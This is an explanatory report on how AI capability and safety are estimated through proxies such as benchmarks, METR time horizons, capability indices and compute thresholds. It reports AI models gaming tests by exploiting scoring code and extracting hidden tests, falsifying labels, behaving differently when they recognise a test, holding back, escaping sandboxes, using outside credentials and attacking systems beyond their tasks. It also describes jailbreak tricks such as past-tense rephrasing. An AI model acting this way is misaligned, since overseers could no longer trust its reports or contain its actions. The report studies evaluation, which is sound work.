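# Deciding about AI when capability and safety can only be estimated roughly

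## What is a proxy indicator, and why do decisions about AI rest on them?

A proxy indicator is something people measure in place of what they want to know. Doctors use blood pressure as a proxy for the risk of a stroke, and lenders use a credit score as a proxy for the chance that a borrower will repay. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, want to know what a new system can do and how likely it is to cause serious harm. Nobody can measure either directly, so they rely on test scores, the computing power used in training, staff surveys and expert opinion.

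On 3 September 2026 the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable AI model it had offered widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, shows fairly clearly that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was much less clear whether Astra would do harmful things that nobody had asked for. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test this. In one simulated research job, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, Astra's written reasoning also showed that it recognised a test, which may change how a model behaves. Apollo concluded that the low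 rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend).

OpenAI released the model anyway because, it said, Astra had respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol across its tests. It also added monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, called the launch irresponsible because OpenAI knew that its most important evidence was questionable. OpenAI and Transformer had the same test results but disagreed about how good a proxy they were for Astra's behaviour in the world.

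### Capability, safety and testing

Capability means what an AI system can do when testers try hard to bring out its best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and it is part of the definition because the same model performs very differently with different instructions, tools and amounts of computing time. An evaluation is a planned test of an AI system, and the plan covers the tasks, tools, budget and scoring.

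*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much elicitation matters. On a set of security tasks called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. When a project called Naptime gave it better supporting software, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on capability, by showing that a system can do a task, but no upper bound, because a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask.

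The test budget has a similar effect. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured AI progress on hacking tasks in May 2026, it capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the cap makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. In other experiments, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens.

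A safety score is a number or grade meant to show how unlikely a system, or the company running it, is to cause serious harm. Safety is harder to assess than capability because it depends not only on capability but also on how the system behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful, what safeguards surround it and who has access. A low capability score can therefore support a claim of safety if the elicitation was good, but a high score does not establish that the system is dangerous in the hands of the people who will use it.

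### Four grades of number

The figures in debates about AI are produced in very different ways, and a reader can rarely tell how from the figure alone.

Some quantities can be measured directly, as when a cook weighs flour on a kitchen scale. Harm from AI can rarely be measured this way, but self-driving cars are an exception because regulators can count crashes and divide them by miles driven.

Other indicators are modelled. A car's navigation system calculates an arrival time from the distance and the current traffic, assuming the traffic won't change much. The arrival time can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. Time horizons, which express an AI model's ability as a length of human working time, are also modelled.

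A mechanic who listens to an engine and says it will last one more winter is making an expert judgement, based on evidence and experience but not calculated with a formula. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contains many such judgements. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed in Anthropic's models as "very unlikely", though one of the lines of evidence behind that rating supports only "somewhat unlikely".

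Finally, there are guesses, such as a fairgoer's estimate of the number of sweets in a jar. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* mentions that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the odds of AI killing off humanity above 10%. Although Hubinger is an expert, his estimate is closer to a guess than to the mechanic's judgment about an engine, because the mechanic has heard many engines and later learned which of them failed, while no one has a run of comparable cases for human extinction.

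A figure can also drop to a lower grade of evidence when someone uses it to support a broader claim. The 17 in 10,000 is a measured rate of false labels in one simulated job. If someone uses it to describe how Astra treats paying customers, it is at best an expert judgement, because someone has to decide how closely the simulation resembles those customers' work.

### Noise and validity

A measured figure can mislead for two unrelated reasons. One is noise, the random variation between runs of a test. The other is poor validity, which means that the proxy does not track the target. Someone who wants to know how fit they are might weigh themselves every morning. The reading varies from day to day, but averaging a month of readings smooths out this noise and gives a very good estimate of weight. Weight is still a poor guide to fitness, because an athlete and a person who never exercises can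 weigh the same.

In symbols, let *b* be the gap between the long-run result of a test and the quantity that people want to know, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of a single run. If testers average *n* independent runs, then

expected squared error = *b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

More runs shrink the second term, random error, towards zero but don't change the first. For Apollo's 17 false labels in 10,000 runs, the usual 95% margin for random error is about 0.1% to 0.3%. A hundred times as many runs would make that range about ten times narrower. But if Astra behaves well because it recognises the test, it will keep doing so however many times the test is run. Likewise, repeating the original CyberSecEval test would only have made its 5% result more precise.

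A gap between a proxy and what it stands for matters less in a comparison if the gap stays constant. A scale that reads two kilograms too heavy still registers a loss of weight. Much of OpenAI's case for Astra was a comparison with Sol, which holds only if the gap is about the same for both models. Test awareness is a reason to doubt that. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, but it found test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of those from the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. To address the problem, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra against 73 for Sol. When the company left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer. This answers part of the objection, but it misses cases where a model recognises a test without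 writing so, and Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol did.

Researchers have begun to check whether AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure what they are supposed to. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 of them rank models, because two tests of the same trait should produce similar rankings. BBQ-accuracy, which is intended to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Benchmarks for different capabilities also agreed with each other about as strongly as benchmarks for the same one. This evidence is indirect, because even valid tests of different capabilities would produce similar rankings if some models were better at everything. But it does give reason to doubt that benchmarks measure the traits they are named for.

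Measuring safety adds another step between the target and the number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which researchers first turn an abstract idea such as harmlessness into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers into a score. Of the safety benchmarks in that review, 68% consist of single exchanges, in which the model answers one message. But much real use consists of long conversations or hours of work with tools.

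### Why nobody measures the danger directly

Decisions about AI rest on proxies because the rate at which AI systems cause serious harm can rarely be measured directly. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that a rate needs a count of harms and a count of the occasions on which harm could have occurred. Both counts exist for cars. For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of people), nobody knows the second count, so a doubling of reported cases could mean more abuse, better detection or more use of the tools. For the worst outcomes, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control, the first count is zero, which could mean that the danger is small or that the systems have only just become able to cause such outcomes.

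Deliberately causing the harm in a test is often unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that testing for some dangerous capabilities might require prompting a model to carry out parts of weapons development. Even ordinary security testing has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Testers can instead simulate the outside world, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked simulated open-source projects outside the limits of its task. However, it also often considered that its surroundings might be fake, so the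 institute could not tell how much the result showed about its behavior in real ones.

An AI system may also be replaced before a long study of it is finished. A year-long study would describe a product that most customers had stopped using. Within about a month of the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the UK institute tested a newer version that solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, eleven weeks after Astra's release.

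AI companies hold much of the existing evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but publish only some of this. There are legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as trade secrets and security, but outsiders still have to do without it. The Hindustan Times reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's external investigators struggled to get the full dataset and could not question the model involved.

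### The gap between tests and real use

Because direct measurement is mostly unavailable, decisions about AI rely heavily on tests done before release. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe the problem that their results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They attribute the gap to three causes.

Many tests do not measure the ability they are named after. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut, or because the question was in its training data. Even a sound test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves with real users. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores changed little. Testers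 also cannot anticipate everything. For example, safeguards that blocked a harmful request have let it through when someone rephrased it in the past tense.

Proxy indicators can err in either direction. Tests tend to overstate usefulness. In one case, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to put a lot of effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Tests can also understate danger, either because the testers didn't draw out everything the model could do or because the model held back, which researchers have seen models do in experiments. Evaluators therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount.

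The report used evidence from before December 2025, and newer models have made its account of what AI can do out of date, but the evaluation gap remains. The OECD, in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, sees a consensus emerging among governments and experts that the gap exists and needs closing promptly. Test awareness, at least, is getting worse. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

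### The decisions and the two mistakes

Proxy indicators inform several kinds of decisions. The most obvious is whether to release a model, and to whom. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally powerful tool (thezvi, *Claude Mythos*). Another is how strong a model's safeguards should be. In 2025 several companies added protections because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons, a practice called precautionary classification.

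A company can also slow its own work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Governments choose which systems to regulate, in some cases by whether the computation used in training passes a set amount, called a compute threshold.

In each of these decisions people can go wrong in two ways.

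| | The danger is real | The danger is not there |
|---|---|---|
| **The indicator suggests danger, and people act on it** | Justified precaution: the harm is smaller or never happens, provided the measure works | False alarm: users go without a useful system, the company loses ground to rivals, a needless rule may stay in force |
| **The indicator shows no danger, and people go ahead** | False reassurance: the harm arrives while safeguards are weak | Justified confidence: people get the benefits at no great risk |

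Anyone who took the 5% on CyberSecEval as the limit of GPT-4 Turbo's ability would have been falsely reassured. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may bring in rules that do not work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This dilemma covers slightly more than the table does, since a government can be right about a danger and still choose a remedy that does not work.

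Moving the cut-off makes one mistake less common and the other more common. Suppose a company lowers the score at which it adds safeguards from 60% to 20% of a set of hacking tasks. It will miss fewer dangerous models but add unnecessary safeguards more often. To reduce both mistakes, it needs a less noisy or more valid indicator.

False reassurance is also easier to discover than a false alarm, because serious harm exposes it. When people take precautions and no harm follows, they usually can't tell whether the precautions prevented it or the danger never existed. GPT-2, an early text-writing model, is an exception. OpenAI at first held it back but later released it, so everyone could see what followed. Thezvi calls the model harmless in hindsight but the original concern highly reasonable, given that OpenAI did not know what effect text on demand would have.

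## Which indicators stand in for AI capability, and how wrong can they be?

Companies, governments and journalists mostly rely on three indicators of AI capability: time horizons, capability indices and training compute. A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, and it is the only one of the three that doesn't involve testing the model's ability.

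### Time horizons

Scores on ordinary benchmarks are hard to interpret for work outside the test, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. It describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

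METR starts with about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. For most of them it pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to work against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

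*p* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person and *p* is the model's chance of completing it. METR fits *h* and *β* to each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on this measure, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's David Rein called the estimate "extremely noisy". The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, or about 3.7 doublings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace the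 interval covers about 13 months of progress, from four and a half months behind the central estimate to nine months ahead of it. If Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, the company could not have determined from this test whether Opus 4.6 needed them.

The interval is so wide partly because the curve is shallow. METR's results put the model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, at only about 70 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. With that slope, doubling the length of a task from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted chance of success only from 50% to 40%, so an error of ten percentage points in the success rate on long tasks can double or halve the horizon. METR also had few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose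 from 14 to 31.

That interval reflects chance in which tasks were in the collection and how the attempts went, but not errors in the analysis. METR (2026) examined such errors in March, after finding a mistake in its own statistics that had made every curve slightly too flat. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6, which Aigazine reported in February, had been 14.5 hours.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
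|---|---|
| First estimate | 14.5 hours |
| After METR corrected its mistake | 12 hours |
| With an adjustment for errors in the human timings | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Using only private tasks, with the adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The human timings are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the time horizons of the best models.

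METR checked the private tasks separately because a model might have seen the public ones in training. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the relevant ones. The model did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks, which moved the result by 40%.

The choice of curve can also make a model's estimated time horizon fall when its results improve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point further out.

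All these figures lie within the original interval, but most of METR's alternative analyses lowered the estimate, so 12 hours was more likely too high than too low. The long-run trend is more reliable than the figure for any single model, because many of the errors affect neighbouring models similarly and a factor of two matters little in a trend that rises from seconds for 2019 models to many hours.

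By the spring METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Adding longer ones would take a lot of skilled work. Having two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours.

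In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results on new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. Models are also improving on work that is hard to score, but from a lower level. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed has the same limit, because it rests on well-specified tasks, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

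### From test hours to working hours

Even if METR could remove all the noise, it would still be unclear what a 27-hour horizon means for someone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite right answer, and the people timed on them had no prior familiarity with them. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too unrealistic to show whether AI will replace knowledge workers. For example, they involve no other agents, and in most of them the model has plenty of resources and mistakes carry no penalty. He also considers METR's sample of people biased and too small.

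OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rough check against real work. It estimates how often the company's agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Treating each range as a single task length near its middle, and fitting METR's formula to these figures, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. This calculation is very rough, because both horizons lie near or below the shortest tasks in the data, but it puts the horizon on OpenAI's own work at less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

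In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. The slower doubling in OpenAI's figures fits that argument. But OpenAI's hours can't be compared directly with METR's, because OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. Work that takes them three hours might take one of METR's contractors a day or more. OpenAI's average also combines very different results. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that runs finished models.

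Which figure to use depends on the decision. OpenAI's is more relevant to forecasting how soon AI could take over a researcher's job. METR's clean tasks may be a fair guide to the danger that a model will break into computer systems, since an attacker can choose a well-defined target and can usually see whether an attack has worked.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because a worker who fails half the time is not much use. Failures may matter less to an attacker who can try again, but retrying has limited benefit because a model's failures cluster on particular tasks. METR gave GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying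 would therefore have lifted it to about two-thirds of the tasks, compared with 94% for four independent attempts that each had a 50% chance of success.

### Capability indices

Time horizons depend on a single collection of tasks. An index can draw on dozens of benchmarks, even though few models have taken all of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, using a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

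expected score = *σ*(*a*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer finds the values of all three that best reproduce the known results.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope (*a*) of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 should score 50%, one with 150 should score 73%, and one with 160 should score 88%. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that evaluators can estimate a model's ability from whichever benchmarks it has taken. Anthropic used its own version of the index, which includes internal tests, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview.

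METR and Epoch use the same formula but measure difficulty differently. METR uses the logarithm of how long a task takes a person, while Epoch infers difficulty from how well the models did. Epoch's index therefore has no natural unit, and adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures AI ability in equal units, the way a rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. People would need such a scale to say that AI is speeding up or that a new model is a big leap. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

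A little algebra supports this. Suppose the best model gains 10 points a year on the scale in the example. If Epoch replaced every ability *C* with *e* raised to the power of 0.1*C*, did the same to the difficulties, and adjusted the formula to match, its predictions for every benchmark would stay the same, but the steady yearly gain would become growth by a factor of 2.7 a year. No test result could show which description is correct. METR's scale avoids part of this problem because an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test. But it is still a unit of human effort, and nobody knows whether going from a one-hour to a two-hour horizon is as big an advance in ability as going from ten hours to twenty.

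The choice of scale affects how much AI progress seems to have accelerated. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with an acceleration of 90% in April 2024. METR's time horizons show an acceleration of 40%, in October 2024. A gradual upward curve on one scale could be a straight line on another, but a sudden break is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because smoothly stretching a scale does not put a sharp bend in a straight line. Together, the two results are reasonable evidence that something changed in 2024, around when companies began to train models to reason at length, but not of how large the change was. When Epoch AI compared four measures of capability in April 2026, it found an acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

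The index is more useful for ranking models, though even there it leaves some doubt. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a rival two points behind might be the stronger model. The index can also be used to check other measures. When METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in May 2026, Marcus pointed out that the model was not far off the trend on Epoch's broader index. Using a capability index to regulate AI, as some have proposed, would be more demanding than using it to rank models, because a legal cut-off needs to mean the same thing from one year to the next.

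### Training compute

Two of the main laws on advanced AI use a compute threshold instead of a capability test. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires its developer to publish information about it on release.

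When lawmakers chose these compute thresholds, larger training runs fairly predictably produced more capable models. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* explains that policymakers could therefore use compute as a proxy for performance and concentrate on the few most capable systems. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, whereas a capability test needs at least a partly trained model. A model that deliberately underperforms, or a tester who fails to elicit its full ability, can lower a test score but not a compute figure. The thresholds also spare university groups and small companies, which could never afford 10²⁵ operations, from having to prove that their models are harmless.

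These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but they do not make it a good measure of danger. A developer can use a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model, and the law will then impose duties that bring little benefit. The filter can also miss a capable model trained with less compute, which has become more likely as training methods improve.

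Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that developers need a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. After two years they need 1/36, so a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴.

The first model would be above both legal thresholds, but its equally capable successor would be below both. The compute needed for that capability would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. A developer that still used 10²⁶ operations after two years would get a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁷ at the start. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to greater capability over time.

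In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Under SB 53, a model trained with so few operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Kaplan's figure does not show which of the Claude models also fell below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

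Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders usually have to infer compute, which a developer can count. Someone who trusted those estimates would have thought that the law covered more models than it did, and that Anthropic's progress depended more on large training runs than it does.

Lawmakers could lower the compute thresholds each year as training becomes more efficient, but thresholds that tracked a fixed level of capability would soon cover large numbers of cheap models. Lawmakers could instead consider how much compute a company controls in total. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total compute may indicate how fast it can advance, even when the compute used in a single training run indicates little about the resulting model.

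Compute thresholds also don't count inference compute, the computation a model uses after training while it works on a problem. A model can use more of it to reason for longer or try several approaches. A model below a legal threshold may therefore do as well as one above it that uses less inference compute, which leaves a gap in the law. Evaluators have a related problem in deciding how much inference compute to allow in a test.

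### Token budgets and second attempts

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much the token budget affects benchmark scores. It gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when they ran out of working memory, they could summarise their progress and carry on. The table compares scores at the usual and larger budgets, averaged across the six models.

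| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
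| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Benchmarks that already allowed large budgets had little left to gain, but this does not explain why a limit more than 600 times higher made almost no difference on HealthBench, which has the smallest usual budget. The large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results on 71 hacking exercises, where ten models had up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit, so even 50 million tokens were too few to measure the most they could do.

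Small token budgets also distort comparisons between models, because newer models usually make better use of extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models in the experiment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early as the budget grew, while those of later models generally kept improving. A test with a low limit can make two generations look closer than they are, which could falsely reassure anyone watching for rapid progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. This takes money and time, and companies often give testers little time. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that saves some of both by ending the test on questions where the result is already clear and continuing on the rest.

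On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they were not. These scores count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or the last answer, and success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. Counting any right answer makes sense for an attacker, who can see when a break-in has worked and needs only one success. But a patient asking for medical advice can't pick out the correct answer from a dozen, so counting only the first or last answer is better for judging how useful a model would be.

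### Cheating

A model can also raise its score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer in a file that the testers meant to hide. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. GPT-5.4 exploited the scoring code in some runs. Its time horizon was about 13 hours with those runs counted as successes, according to gentic.news, and about 6 hours with them counted as failures, as OpenAI noted in a May 2026 post on third-party evaluations. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 ranked above it by the first method and below it by the second.

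METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
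| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Each way of counting attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting them as failures can make the model look weaker than it is, because it may have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a way around a test takes some skill, and that skill may be dangerous in itself. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

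METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

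## What do safety scores measure, and what do they miss?

Safety scores come from three kinds of assessment. The first tests how a model behaves, by counting its harmful answers, its refusals or its misconduct in simulated work. The second measures the strength of the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. In the third, outside organisations grade whole companies on their safety practices.

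### Behaviour in tests

Anthropic's recommendations in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) define a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A capability test can show that a model knows how to make a poison, while a safety evaluation shows whether it will tell a user who asks. The definition also covers unintended harm, such as a wrong answer to someone who asks for the right dose of a drug.

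In the simplest tests, a model receives a fixed list of requests for dangerous instructions, abusive content and the like, and a person or another AI model marks its answers. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* also describes red-teaming, in which researchers try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions. A fixed list makes it easy to compare models. Red-teaming can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but its results depend on how skilled and persistent the researchers are.

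Testers can give a model that uses tools a simulated job and count how often it breaks the rules. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most could be solved only by getting out of the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. With 1,800 scenarios, the 95% margin for random error on a rate near 3% is about plus or minus 0.8 percentage points. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could therefore be due to chance, but the drop from 39% is too large for that.

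An overall score can hide changes in opposite directions. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5. It cooperated somewhat more readily with people who wanted to misuse it, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. A business that wants a reliable assistant might therefore consider Mythos 5.1 safer, while a regulator worried about criminal misuse might prefer Opus 5.

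### Refusals

Counting refusals can overstate a model's safety, though it is a tempting measure because refusals are easy to count. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, gives an example from Anthropic's November advice. A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm could score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would offer no support to a person in crisis and would not direct them to human help. Anthropic therefore regards the refusal itself as a failure.

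Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes a model that got a perfect score on a test of social bias. When researchers looked at its responses, they found that it was not answering the questions.

Testers can avoid this problem by measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, and a model that answers everything scores the reverse. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to measure both. Scoring then takes more expertise, because someone who knows the subject has to decide what a good answer contains. If an AI model does the scoring, Anthropic recommends checking its scores against those of human experts.

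A high safety score for a model's answer to a single message can be misleading. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out that a person can spread a harmful goal over several messages that each look harmless. Anthropic likewise warns that a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly.

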